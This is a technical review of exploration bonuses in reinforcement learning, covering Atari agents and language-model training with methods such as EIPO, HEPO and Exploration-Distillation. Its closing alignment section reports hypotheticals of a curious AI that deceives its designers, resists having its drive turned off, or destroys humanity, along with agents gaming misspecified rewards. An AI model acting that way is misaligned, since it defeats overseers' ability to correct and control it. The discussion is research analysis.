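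α fell for about the first 500,000 frames of training, leveled off as the agent began to find the goal, and rose after about a million. The update rule would produce this rise if the task policy learned to stay at the goal while the dots still distracted the mixed policy. The early fall is harder to explain, since α shouldn't move while neither policy earns any reward. A few early rewards, or errors in the estimated difference between the policies, may have caused it.

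### Sixty-one Atari games

In the Atari tests, every method used PPO and had at least five runs per game. Most runs lasted 49 million frames, and those in Montezuma's Revenge lasted twice as long. The original RND experiments were much longer, at 1.97 billion frames.

The researchers compared methods by their probability of improvement. For each game, they paired every run of one method with every run of the other and counted how often the first scored higher, with ties counting as half. With five runs each there are 25 pairs, so 15 wins and two ties would give 16/25, or 0.64. The final figure combines all the games and shows how consistently one method beats another, but not by how much.

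The probability that RND beat training on task reward alone was 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.52. Taïga and colleagues had also found no general benefit in their benchmark, which used a different learning algorithm. The probability that EIPO beat training on task reward alone was 0.65, with an interval of 0.62 to 0.67.

The table gives average scores for eight of the games. "Rescaled RND" divides the task reward by a running measure of its spread. The fading bonus, the decoupled baseline and EIPO also rescale the task reward this way.

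| Game | Task reward only | RND | Rescaled RND | Fading bonus | Decoupled | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 0 | 2,485 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,439 | 1,146 |
| James Bond | 13,400 | 4,000 | 13,500 | 12,300 | 15,000 | 15,400 |
| Elevator Action | 45,700 | 9,800 | 12,100 | 19,300 | 42,600 | 48,300 |
| Star Gunner | 21,000 | 16,400 | 16,900 | 32,300 | 42,300 | 50,800 |
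| Gopher | 5,500 | 13,000 | 2,900 | 11,000 | 10,000 | 4,900 |
| Enduro | 1,025 | 798 | 815 | 1,096 | 678 | 1,093 |
| Boxing | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 2 | 80 |

The paper's opening example of a harmful bonus is James Bond, where RND lowered the score by 70%. Rescaling the task reward was enough to undo the damage, so the problem in that game seems to have been that λ didn't suit the scale of the task reward. Designers could fix that without a constraint or a second policy.

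In Elevator Action, rescaling recovered very little of the lost performance, and the fading bonus recovered somewhat more. EIPO and the decoupled baseline both came close to or exceeded the performance of the agent without a bonus. This is the clearest case in the table of a bonus pulling a policy away from the task.

EIPO doesn't always match the better of RND and task-only training. In Gopher, it scored 4,900, while RND scored 13,000. The constraint may not explain EIPO's low score, since rescaled RND scored even lower.

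EIPO matched both RND and task-only training on simulated robots, but these tests added little because rewards were so frequent that RND itself made no visible difference. On Atari, EIPO also beat NoisyNets, the most consistent method in the earlier benchmark. With PPO, however, NoisyNets did not consistently improve on task-only training. Chen and colleagues suspect that its random changes to the network's weights produce data that an on-policy algorithm can't use properly.

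### A fading bonus and hand-picked weights

A much simpler method lowered the bonus weight linearly to a preset minimum. It did better than constant RND overall, and EIPO beat it with a probability of 0.59, a smaller lead than EIPO's complexity might suggest. In Montezuma's Revenge, the fading bonus scored about as well as the constant one. Forbes and colleagues, by contrast, found that scores in that game collapsed as a scheduled bonus approached zero.

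α changed differently in each game, so no single fixed schedule could have matched it in all of them. In most games α rose over time, which gradually reduced the bonus's influence. But in Carnival it fell towards the end of training, just as the score jumped.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether RND would match EIPO if they tuned λ separately for each game. They tried five weights in each of six games, from one that made the bonus far larger than the task reward to one that made it far smaller. The weight that made the two about equal was 388 in Enduro, 23 in James Bond and 5 in Venture. Making them about equal helped a great deal in James Bond but hurt in Yars' Revenge. James Bond is considered easy to explore, yet a bonus larger than the task reward worked better there than a very small one.

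EIPO outperformed the tuned RND agents, and the researchers concluded that the weight needs to change during training. That is plausible, but the five weights tried for RND were widely spaced and could easily have missed the best one. EIPO also has a second policy that gathers part of the data, and that policy's data could help even if α never changed.

### The result against decoupling

The decoupled baseline scored far below RND and EIPO in the games where RND beat task-only training. Chen and colleagues selected 30 such games and normalized the scores so that random play gets 0 and the task-only agent gets 1. RND averaged 385, EIPO 436 and the decoupled baseline 1.54.

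Almost all of this gap comes from one game. The task-only agent averaged 0.2 points in Montezuma's Revenge, so RND's 2,280 points become a normalized score of about 11,400. Averaged over 30 games, that score contributes about 380 of RND's average of 385. It also widens the confidence interval for that average, which runs from 86 to 757. The medians are more informative, at 1.22 for RND, 1.13 for EIPO and 1.00 for the decoupled baseline. In a typical game from this group, the decoupled agent did about as well as the task-only agent, which had no bonus.

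The choice of games also favors RND, because selecting games where RND won also selects some of its lucky runs. Chen and colleagues use these 30 games as a stand-in for games that are hard to explore, but the group includes Boxing, where RND averaged 79.9 and the task-only agent averaged 79.5.

Across the 60 games whose scores the paper lists, the decoupled baseline beat RND in 30, lost in 28 and tied in two. It lost 23 times and won seven in the selected games, but won 23 times and lost five in the others. It avoided much of the harm that RND did but missed many of the gains, as an agent that barely explored would. In Venture, however, the decoupled baseline scored 1,439, more than both RND and EIPO, while the task-only agent scored 102.

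The baseline also differs from the Decoupled RL of Schäfer and colleagues, in which the penalty for diverging policies was an optional addition whose strength they tuned. Chen and colleagues moved the method from DeepSea and Hallway to Atari, used RND as the bonus and built the penalty into the explorer's objective:

r_task + r_bonus − D

where D is the KL divergence between the two policies.

The penalty could explain the zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Until the task policy scores, its training doesn't favor any action over another, so an explorer that has to stay close to it will also act more or less at random. The explorer would then seldom reach the first key, and the task policy would have no reward to learn from. The paper doesn't include a run without the penalty, which could have tested this explanation. It also doesn't specify whether the baseline's scores come from its task policy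 or from its explorer.

Chen and colleagues argue that EIPO's advantage comes from its constraint, and that keeping two policies similar is not enough. But EIPO's task policy also plays games itself, while a decoupled task policy learns only from the explorer's games. Learning from its own games fixes many of the errors that come from learning on another agent's data, so this may account for part of EIPO's advantage.

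The result shows that adding a second policy to a learning algorithm doesn't always keep all the benefits of a bonus. But it doesn't show that a task policy must miss what an explorer finds. Never Give Up's bonus-free policy scored well in Montezuma's Revenge, though with far more training and experience of its own.

### A different bonus

One choice of EIPO's own settings, including the starting value of α and the step size β, worked for RND in all 61 games. Chen and colleagues reused these settings with inverse-dynamics curiosity in six games, and the gains were less consistent. EIPO kept up with the curious agent where curiosity helped, but it closed the gap to task-only training in only some of the games where curiosity hurt.

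In Kaboom!, the screen flashes in bright colors when the agent dies, so this bonus rewards dying. EIPO reduced the damage. In Enduro, the conflict between bonus and task was more extreme, and EIPO still performed poorly because it couldn't turn the bonus off completely. The bonus keeps a weight of λ/(1 + α), and if the bonus is large enough, α may not grow enough to suppress it before training ends. A task policy that never receives the bonus doesn't have this problem.

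### Later tests and successors

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, tested EIPO on 29 simulated robot tasks. Hong and Agrawal had also worked on EIPO. The extra reward was a heuristic reward, which designers write to guide a robot, for example by encouraging it to stay upright. EIPO did better than training on the task reward alone but no better than training on the heuristic reward alone. Potential-based shaping, which guarantees that the best policy stays the same, did not even improve on training with the task reward alone.

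Lee and colleagues' own method, HEPO, instead requires the final policy to earn at least as much task reward as a policy trained only on the heuristic reward. Each of the two policies also collects half the data in every round. HEPO beat heuristic-only training with a probability of 0.62. In further tests on three of the tasks, HEPO did clearly worse when its baseline was a policy trained only on the task reward, as in EIPO, and also when the two policies took turns collecting data. Lee and colleagues suspect that taking turns hurts because a batch from only one policy differs too much from what the other would do, the same distribution shift that affects decoupled methods.

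HEPO also beat EIPO in Montezuma's Revenge with RND as the extra reward. It reached the original RND agent's level in a fifth of the 2 billion frames that agent took. But in that case HEPO's constraint compares it with a policy trained only to seek novelty. In a game where seeking novelty doesn't help with the task, such a policy would score so little that almost any other would satisfy the constraint. Then α would fall to zero, and HEPO would train on the plain sum of task reward and bonus. HEPO therefore suits extra rewards that are a good guide to the task, but it gives up much of EIPO's protection against those that aren't. It also isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy for the task.

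Other researchers have dropped the second policy. *CIM* (2022) compares the agent's task reward with a target value and gives the bonus less weight while the agent is below the target. The method in *The Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma Revisited* (2024) adjusts the balance separately for each state. Adding it to RND raised the average score in Montezuma's Revenge from 1,810 to 6,390.

Chen and colleagues hoped EIPO would become the standard way to explore. But *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that designers still typically fix the bonus weight and tune it by hand, and proposes another method for adapting the weight automatically.

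*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) also uses separate policies. It trains several exploratory policies, each on a different bonus, and a base policy for the task. The algorithm works out how changes to each exploratory policy would affect that policy's task reward, and uses this to update the base policy. The base policy can therefore learn from what the exploratory policies find, while its objective contains only the task reward.

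## A separate explorer for language models

Most agents in the earlier experiments knew little or nothing when training began. A language model starts reinforcement learning already able to write and answer questions on thousands of subjects, but the task reward usually tests only one of its abilities. An exploration bonus could damage the others without lowering the task reward, and further training would not repair them. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, use this argument to motivate a separate explorer. Their method beat ordinary training on three models, but their experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the exploration bonus.

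### Training on answers that a program can check

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the state is the problem and the text so far, and the action is the next token. When the model finishes, a program checks its answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution. The whole response gets one reward, typically 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

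GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, has no value function. It samples a group of responses to each problem and gives each response an advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two responses out of eight are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Several experiments below use DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that, among other changes, lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster.

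Random actions are even less useful for language models than in DeepSea. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) points out that a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so a random choice usually produces nonsense. Sampling only from likely tokens avoids the nonsense, but the model may then just reword the same solution.

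### Pass@k and the narrowing of solutions

Researchers measure how widely a model's attempts range with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@16 of 50%. A model that solves every problem one time in five has a pass@1 of only 20%, but its pass@16 is 97%. To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n responses to each problem, count the c correct ones, and average this quantity over the problems:

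1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. A problem that the model solves in 2 of 64 attempts has a pass@1 of 3% and a pass@16 of 44%.

RLVR raises pass@1, but it can lower pass@k for large k. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Both methods earn the same reward, but A appears six times as often, so training reinforces it about six times as much. B doesn't appear in 43% of groups of eight samples. A's share of the correct solutions therefore tends to grow.

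The narrowing also spreads to problems the model has never solved. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) compared models during training with the original models, using the same number of samples for each. The models in training produced fewer distinct answers to unsolved problems than the original models did, even though these problems give no direct training signal. Eventually they had also solved fewer of the training problems.

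The effect depends on the setting. When Dilkes and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose from 8.0% to 10.4%, but pass@256 fell from 51.2% to 48.3%, equivalent to three or four of the 120 test problems. In a 4-billion-parameter model, pass@256 rose slightly, from 63.3% to 64.2%. Before training, that model exceeded the length limit in 21.6% of its responses, and training nearly eliminated this failure.

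### Bonuses for a single model

Several groups have added an exploration bonus to the training of a single model and reported gains. *Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used RND, with two small networks that took a whole response as input. When the networks took every partial response as input instead, short openings dominated their training data, because every response has a short opening but only some become long.

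Gao and colleagues gave the bonus only to wrong answers, reduced it over time and added it after computing the advantages. If all the responses in a group are wrong, the ordinary advantages are zero, so the bonus alone determines what the model learns. It favors unfamiliar attempts until one succeeds. Because the bonus is added after the advantages are computed, novel wrong answers can't make a correct answer's advantage negative. They tested the method on Countdown-4, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. Average accuracy over five runs rose from 38.7% to 47.4%. A very large bonus weight made the results worse.

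Song and colleagues counted final answers instead of whole responses because the original models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per problem on average. The Nth time the model gives a particular answer to a problem, it earns a bonus of about 1/√N. The update leaves out the tokens of the final answer so the model can't learn to collect the bonus by attaching a new answer to the same reasoning.

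This bonus helped the models solve more training problems but didn't reliably improve their test scores. Song and colleagues suggest that repeated visits to wrong answers hurt generalization. The 1/√N formula suits rewards that vary by chance, but a checker always scores the same answer the same way, so one visit is enough to learn the reward. Their improved version subtracts a constant from the bonus. If the constant is 0.5, an answer gets a positive bonus the first three times it appears, no bonus the fourth time and a negative one after that. In one setting with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best pass@1 was 40.3% without a bonus, 39.7% with the plain bonus and 41.9% with the improved one.

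Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measured novelty from the model's own internal activations. Let φ be a list of numbers that summarizes the activations for a response. A common form of their bonus, called an elliptical bonus, is

r_bonus = √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ), with Σ = I + the sum of φφᵀ over past responses

When φ has length 1, the bonus is 0.1 if φ points in the same direction as all 99 past responses, about 0.71 if it is at 45 degrees to them, and 1 if it is at right angles. For a response that has already appeared n times, the formula gives 1/√(1 + n), so it extends the count bonus to responses that are similar but not identical. Tuyls and colleagues report significant improvements from such bonuses. Punjwani and Goldblum later used a version of the bonus for their separate explorer, and average accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 45.6%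 for training without any bonus.

Designers can also encourage variety without a bonus by training on pass@k. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, note that bonuses need careful tuning against the task reward. Under a pass@k objective, a correct response raises the score only if the other k − 1 responses are wrong. With k = 8, the chance that the other seven are all wrong is 0.8% for a problem that the model solves half the time, and 70% for one that it solves one time in twenty. Training therefore concentrates on the harder problems. This suits a model whose users will sample several answers and check them, but it is a different objective from getting a single answer right.

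*Order-Grad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other weightings of the best and worst responses in a group. It also reports a problem similar to the one with exploration bonuses. Adding a reward for short answers to the reward for correct ones gave poor results, while using separate objectives for length and correctness shortened the answers with little loss of accuracy.

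### The explorer in Exploration-Distillation

Punjwani and Goldblum call their method Exploration-Distillation, or ExpDis. It trains two copies of the same model. The explorer is the exploration policy, and the student is the task policy that the designers eventually use. The explorer trains with DAPO on the reward

r = r_correct + λ · r_novelty · [correct] + r_length

where r_correct is 1 or −1, the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r_length is a penalty of up to 1 for responses close to the length limit. With λ = 0.5, two correct solutions with novelties of 0.8 and 0.2 earn 1.4 and 1.1, and a wrong answer earns −1 or less however novel it is. When the researchers paid the bonus for every response, training became unstable because the explorer could increase its reward by writing novel nonsense.

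Gao and colleagues' bonus helps a model look for a first success, while the ExpDis bonus rewards new ways of solving problems that the model can already solve at least sometimes. The explorer earns no bonus on a problem it never solves, so the bonus doesn't lead it step by step to a distant reward as it would in DeepSea. The bonus can help with such problems only if the variety learned on other problems carries over.

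The novelty term is RND's prediction error, computed from the explorer's activations at three depths in the network. These activations change as the explorer trains, so a familiar solution may look new even if its text hasn't changed.

### From the explorer's solutions to the student

The student never receives the bonus. It learns from the explorer only through written solutions, called traces. An acceptable trace has a correct final answer, ends within a token limit and contains no repetitive loops. The method keeps the shortest one for each problem, up to 500 traces per round. This filter doesn't check for other habits that the student might pick up from the explorer.

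The student first learns to imitate the traces by predicting each of their tokens (supervised fine-tuning). It then trains with DAPO on the ordinary reward, without the bonus. As in Go-Explore, reinforcement learning after imitation lets the student correct its own mistakes.

One round uses 200 reinforcement learning updates for the explorer and 100 for the student, and the DAPO baseline gets the same total of 300. Each update uses 16 responses to each of four problems. Designers can train several explorers in parallel and pool their traces, or repeat the procedure for more rounds. In later rounds, the new explorers and the new student both start from the previous student. Each round uses different problems, and over four rounds λ falls from 0.75 to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25.

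With the total number of updates fixed, adding rounds raised pass@1 more than adding explorers. Increasing both worked best, up to about three explorers and four rounds. At that setting, each explorer gets only 16 or 17 updates per round. The RND predictor starts over for every explorer and takes one training step per update, so it can learn little about which solutions are familiar. Much of the bonus in the full method may therefore reflect the random starting weights of the two RND networks.

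### Results on three models

The table shows average pass@1, in percent, on five mathematics tests. Three are the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B have 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and Ministral-3-3B has about 3 billion. "DAPO + bonus" trains a single model with the RND bonus at λ = 0.5.

| Model | Before training | DAPO | DAPO, four times as long | DAPO + bonus | ExpDis, one round | ExpDis, full |
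|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.42 | 45.63 | 47.28 | 45.08 | 48.93 | 51.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.06 | 62.58 | 63.64 | 62.20 | 64.69 | 66.50 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 27.95 | 29.63 | 30.90 | 29.21 | 32.16 | 34.76 |

ExpDis scored highest on all three models, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts. On Qwen3-1.7B, pass@64 was 74.6% for DAPO, 77.8% for one round of ExpDis and 83.0% for the full method. On all three models, pass@64 was slightly higher after DAPO alone than before training, so DAPO didn't narrow the models by this measure.

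More than half of the one-round gain on Qwen3-1.7B came from AIME 2026, where the score rose from 37.7% to 46.3%. On the other four tests, the average gain was about 2 points.

Adding the bonus directly did little damage. DAPO + bonus scored only 0.4 to 0.6 points below DAPO and still beat the untrained models. Removing this harm entirely would gain Qwen3-1.7B only about half a point, while one round of ExpDis scored 3.3 points above DAPO. Most of that advantage must come from something other than keeping the bonus out of the final model's reward.

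The figures for two of the comparison runs look calculated instead of measured. For all three models and every k the paper reports from 1 to 64, the DAPO + bonus score lies three quarters of the way from the untrained model's score to DAPO's, and the score for the longer DAPO run lies halfway between DAPO's and that of one-round ExpDis. Both patterns hold to within about 0.01 points in all 21 cases, and separate training runs would almost never line up like this. The exact size of the bonus's direct harm therefore needs confirmation. But Punjwani and Goldblum report a further test, with three runs and values of λ from 0.25 to 2, in which the bonus also lowered the average score.

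The comparison also leaves out the most successful single-model methods, Gao and colleagues' fading bonus for wrong answers and Song and colleagues' improved count bonus. The results therefore don't show that a separate explorer is better than a well-designed bonus for a single model.

### Damage outside mathematics

Punjwani and Goldblum tested the argument about unmeasured abilities on five other benchmarks, which cover general and scientific knowledge (MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and following instructions (IFEval). The single model trained with the bonus improved at mathematics but scored below the untrained model on these benchmarks, while ExpDis avoided this decline.

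The researchers call the drops modest. They suspect the damage would build up in much longer training runs but haven't tested this. If it did, reducing the bonus to zero before training ends wouldn't necessarily help. A game-playing agent can relearn how to score after the bonus is gone because it still receives the game's reward, but a language model that trains only on mathematics has no comparable reward for remembering chemistry.

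The bonus also tended to make the models' reasoning less faithful, meaning the written steps supported the final answer less well. A checker that tests only the answer can't detect this. In ExpDis, the effect was mild by the last round.

### Which stages of the method matter

Punjwani and Goldblum removed stages from the one-round method on Qwen3-1.7B and measured pass@1 on AIME 2024:

| Training | Pass@1 |
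|---|---|
| DAPO | 50.05 |
| Unfiltered traces, then student training | 49.79 |
| Filtered traces, no student training | 49.84 |
| Filtered traces, then student training | 52.76 |

Each result is based on 64 responses to each of 30 problems. The first three results are within five correct responses of one another, while the complete method produced 52 more correct responses than DAPO. Neither filtering nor student training was enough without the other. In a separate experiment with three explorers, keeping every correct trace gave an average of 48.95% across the five tests, almost the same as with a single explorer. Keeping only the shortest acceptable trace per problem raised the average to 49.47%.

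The filter doesn't fully protect the student from a large bonus. The next table shows the average number of different final answers Qwen3-1.7B gave to each AIME 2024 problem.

| λ | Explorer | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.60 | 9.63 |
| 0.5 | 12.61 | 9.93 |
| 0.75 | 14.44 | 10.02 |
| 1 | 16.28 | 9.30 |
| 2 | 23.61 | 7.87 |

The untrained model gave 8.94 different answers and DAPO gave 8.50. At λ = 2, the explorer's answers were the most varied in the table and the student's were the least varied, below both baselines. The student's wording also became less varied.

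Each AIME problem has only one correct answer, so when an explorer gives 23 different answers, at least 22 are wrong. The filter discards the wrong attempts. The student lost diversity, possibly because the remaining traces cover fewer problems or a narrower set of methods. Even at this weight, the student was more accurate than the untrained model. The student was most accurate when the weight λ was about 0.5, so designers still have to tune it, though a bad choice does less damage than it would in a single model.

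### The missing explorer without a bonus

These tests used values of λ from 0.25 to 2. Punjwani and Goldblum report no results for an explorer with λ = 0, which would have gone through the same steps without a novelty bonus. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain came from exploration.

Training on a model's correct solutions can help even without a reward for novelty. To build DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned its original model on correct traces from a version already trained with reinforcement learning, then ran reinforcement learning again. ExpDis also selects the shortest correct traces, which may teach a student to reason more efficiently and finish within the length limit. The student also practiced with a learning rate one fifth of the DAPO baseline's.

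Some evidence suggests that the bonus matters. The student's score changed with λ, and its solutions to AIME 2024 problems used a wider range of approaches than DAPO's, as classified by a model trained to recognize solution methods. The average score was 48.93% with RND. Replacing RND with an elliptical bonus gave 48.06%, and replacing it with a bonus based on the distance to similar past solutions gave 47.37%, so the choice of bonus changed the score by up to 1.6 points. But all three versions beat DAPO by at least 1.7 points, and an explorer with no bonus might have done so too.

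In their robot experiments, Mark and colleagues ran a control that isolated the harm the bonus does to a final policy. For ExpDis, it is more important to know whether the bonus makes the explorer's traces any more useful.

### An exploring head on a shared network

Another design for language models did include a version without an exploration reward, and the exploration reward turned out to be unnecessary. In R²PO, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *R²PO*, introduced, the exploration policy and the task policy share almost the whole network. A small extra module, the rollout head, adjusts the probabilities of the next token during training. Its output is added to that of the model's ordinary final layer:

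task policy = softmax(f(H)), exploration policy = softmax(f(H) + g(H))

H is the output of the shared network, f is the ordinary final layer and g is the rollout head. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Since g starts at zero, the two policies are identical at first.

Training alternates between two stages. In the first, only the rollout head learns, and its reward for a response is 1 divided by the number of responses in the group that received the same task reward. If one response in eight is correct, it earns 1 and each wrong one earns 1/7. If seven are correct, the single wrong one earns 1. The head therefore learns to produce groups that contain both successes and failures. Such groups are useful because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose task rewards are all equal. In the second stage, the head stays fixed and generates the responses, while the rest of the network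 learns from the task reward. The designers discard the head after training.

R²PO freezes the shared network whenever it uses the exploration reward, so it avoids the interference suspected in Never Give Up. The exploration reward can still influence the task policy, but only through the responses the head generates.

R²PO raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 80.74% to 83.17% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 42.2% to 45.6% on the harder MATH-500. It raised the larger Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 2.8 points on MATH-500 but made no difference on GSM8K.

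Wang and colleagues then trained the rollout head on the task reward alone. With the smaller model, accuracy on GSM8K was 83.55%, compared with 83.17% with the exploration reward, a difference of only about five of the 1,319 test problems. A version without the head, which alternately froze different parts of the network, reached 82.18%. The training schedule therefore accounted for more than half of the 2.4-point gain over GRPO, and the exploration reward added nothing measurable. A similar result is quite possible for ExpDis, although its explorer is a separate model and its bonus works differently.

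### Exploring by instruction

Dilkes and colleagues also use a single network for both roles, but without a novelty bonus. In their method, instruction-conditioned exploration (ICE), the model explores by following an instruction in its prompt to try a particular approach, such as looking for symmetry in the problem. Each group of eight responses includes five with a different fixed instruction each and three with no instruction. The ordinary task reward applies to all eight.

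The finished model has to work without these instructions, because nobody knows in advance which one suits a new problem. ICE therefore adds a second training objective that makes the model more likely to write, without an instruction, the correct solutions it found with one. As in ExpDis, filtering was essential. In a single run where the model was also trained to reproduce wrong solutions, its score was 12.9% below DAPO's.

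On Qwen3-1.7B, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per response, ICE raised average pass@1 over five runs from 24.4% to 25.6%, a relative gain of 5.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the absolute gain was 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. Without the copying objective, the relative gain was 1.9% and could easily have been due to chance. On Qwen3-4B, ICE scored 34.5% and DAPO 36.1%, a relative loss of 4.5%, but with three runs each, this difference could also be due to chance.

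The instructions explain much of the difference between the two models. Before any training, they raised the smaller model's pass@256 from 51.2% to 54.4%, so they led it to correct solutions that it otherwise missed, but they lowered the larger model's pass@256 from 63.3% to 55.8%. Designers can run this test before paying for reinforcement learning. A similar test of an explorer's traces could show whether the explorer finds solutions that the original model doesn't.

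Even on the smaller model, the wider exploration didn't carry over to the finished policy. Without instructions, the policy's pass@256 was 47.5%, compared with 48.3% for DAPO and 51.2% before training. Putting the instructions back in the prompt raised it to 50.8%. The model could still reach most of those solutions, but the copying objective had mainly made it more accurate on a single attempt.

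## What the argument means for alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. A bonus that draws an agent away from its task causes a small failure of alignment, and more capable systems might fail in the same way with worse results. A separate task policy removes one cause of this failure because its reward leaves out the bonus. It can't correct a flawed task reward or make the explorer safe as it gathers data. If both policies are language models that start from the same model, the task policy may also pick up traits from the explorer's data that a filter can't detect.

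### Could curiosity become a goal of its own?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would learn much as brains do, discusses curiosity in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, last revised in January 2026. He distinguishes outer misalignment, where the reward doesn't match what the designers want, from inner misalignment, where the agent's learned values don't match the reward. He treats curiosity mainly as an outer problem, since the designers knowingly reward something they don't ultimately want.

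Byrnes thinks a powerful system of this kind may need a curiosity drive to develop at all. But it might satisfy its curiosity by sacrificing things people care about far more. In a deliberately extreme example, an AI that is curious about the digits of π wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with computers to calculate more digits.

Byrnes expects that designers can turn the drive off once the system is intelligent enough, and that doing so should eventually make it more capable. But they may have to find the right moment by trial and error, with systems that might already be trying to deceive them. A badly chosen schedule for the bonus lowered the agent's score in Montezuma's Revenge, but if designers leave the drive on too long in a more intelligent system, the system could be able to resist having it turned off.

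The timing would matter less if the task policy never received the bonus. However, Byrnes has in mind a single system that keeps learning throughout its life, and it isn't clear how designers would split it into an explorer and a task policy. The explorer would also still be capable and curious. If it takes such a system to find what the task policy needs to learn, the designers face the danger before they have a task policy.

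Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, disputed the common assumption that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will come to want reward. Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If designers reward a robot for putting trash in a bin, they strengthen its tendencies to notice trash, pick it up and carry it to the bin. This works even if the robot never thinks about reward, so there is no general reason to expect the robot to value reward above everything else. Turner's argument was about policy-gradient methods such as PPO, in which the agent doesn't plan with a model of the world.

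Applied to exploration, this suggests that an agent trained with a novelty bonus would learn the habits that had earned bonuses, such as opening unfamiliar doors, rather than learn to seek the bonus itself. The RND agent that kept jumping over a rolling skull may have had only a habit of approaching certain dangers, not a general taste for novelty. Such habits are less alarming than Byrnes's example, but they can outlast the bonus, because further training on the task weakens them only where they reduce task reward. This is a reason to use a task policy that never received the bonus.

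By the same reasoning, a separate task policy can't guarantee that the agent learns the intended task. If every goal in training happens to be red, task reward strengthens a tendency to approach red objects as much as a tendency to reach goals. Removing the bonus doesn't determine which of these the policy learns.

Turner's argument doesn't change the bandit example, because a learner that compares the average total from two arms will pull the one with the higher total, whatever we say it wants. Turner objects to extending such results to large networks in the real world. Proofs that a learner reaches the best policy usually require it to keep trying every action. An agent that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself, so Turner expects capable agents to explore less, and the proofs don't apply to agents that do.

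Turner has since become somewhat less confident, because language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't by itself produce a system that puts reward above the task. It is also uncertain whether this holds for systems that plan with a learned model, since they could search directly for actions with high predicted reward.

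### How a small reward for a means can give the worst result

Even if trained agents don't want reward, it is useful to know how bad the best policy for a slightly wrong reward can be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, constructed an example in which it is the worst possible policy for the correct reward. The example has three states:

| State | Correct reward per step | Result of moving on |
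|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | The agent reaches the means with probability ε and otherwise stays where it is |
| Means | −1 | The agent reaches the goal |
| Goal | M | The agent returns to the common state |

The agent can also stay in the common state or at the means, but it can't stay at the goal. The designers want the highest average reward per step over the long run.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on takes 102 steps on average to complete a round trip and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the means forever gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

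Suppose the designers train the agent on a reward that mistakenly gives 5 for the means. Staying there earns 5 per step. A round trip earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, because each visit to the goal sends the agent back for a long wait. The best policy for this reward is therefore to go to the means and stay there, which loses 1 per step by the designers' standard.

Marklund and colleagues study one source of such errors, which they call conflation. The designers' reward is partly replaced by the long-run value of each state:

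(1 − β) · r + β · V*

Here r is the correct reward, V* is how much being in a state improves the agent's prospects under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation. The means gives a reward of −1 but leads to a reward of 100, so its value is about 97 higher than the common state's. If we set the common state's value to zero, conflation with β = 0.05 turns the reward for the means from −1 into about 3.9. In this example, any β above about 0.02 makes the agent stop there. By the theorem, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, the best policy for the conflated reward earns a correct reward of −1 per step once M is large enough and ε small enough.

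Conflation can arise when a system learns its reward from people's choices. A person comparing two short clips may prefer the one that ends in a promising position, and a common learning method treats that preference as a reward for being in that position. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment on Montezuma's Revenge in which an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top.

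The theorem doesn't cover novelty bonuses. They depend on what the agent has already seen, and a new state can earn a high bonus even if it leads nowhere. But the proof of the theorem uses a lemma that applies to any incorrect reward r̂. The best policy for r̂ stops at the means if both of these conditions hold:

r̂(means) > r̂(common)

r̂(means) > (r̂(common) + ε · r̂(goal)) / (1 + ε)

Suppose the means has a permanent bonus b and the other states have none, so that r̂(means) = λb − 1. With the numbers above, the agent stops there if λb exceeds about 1.99, or 2% of the reward at the goal. Unpredictable noise at the means could have this effect. If all three states had the same permanent bonus, the best policy wouldn't change.

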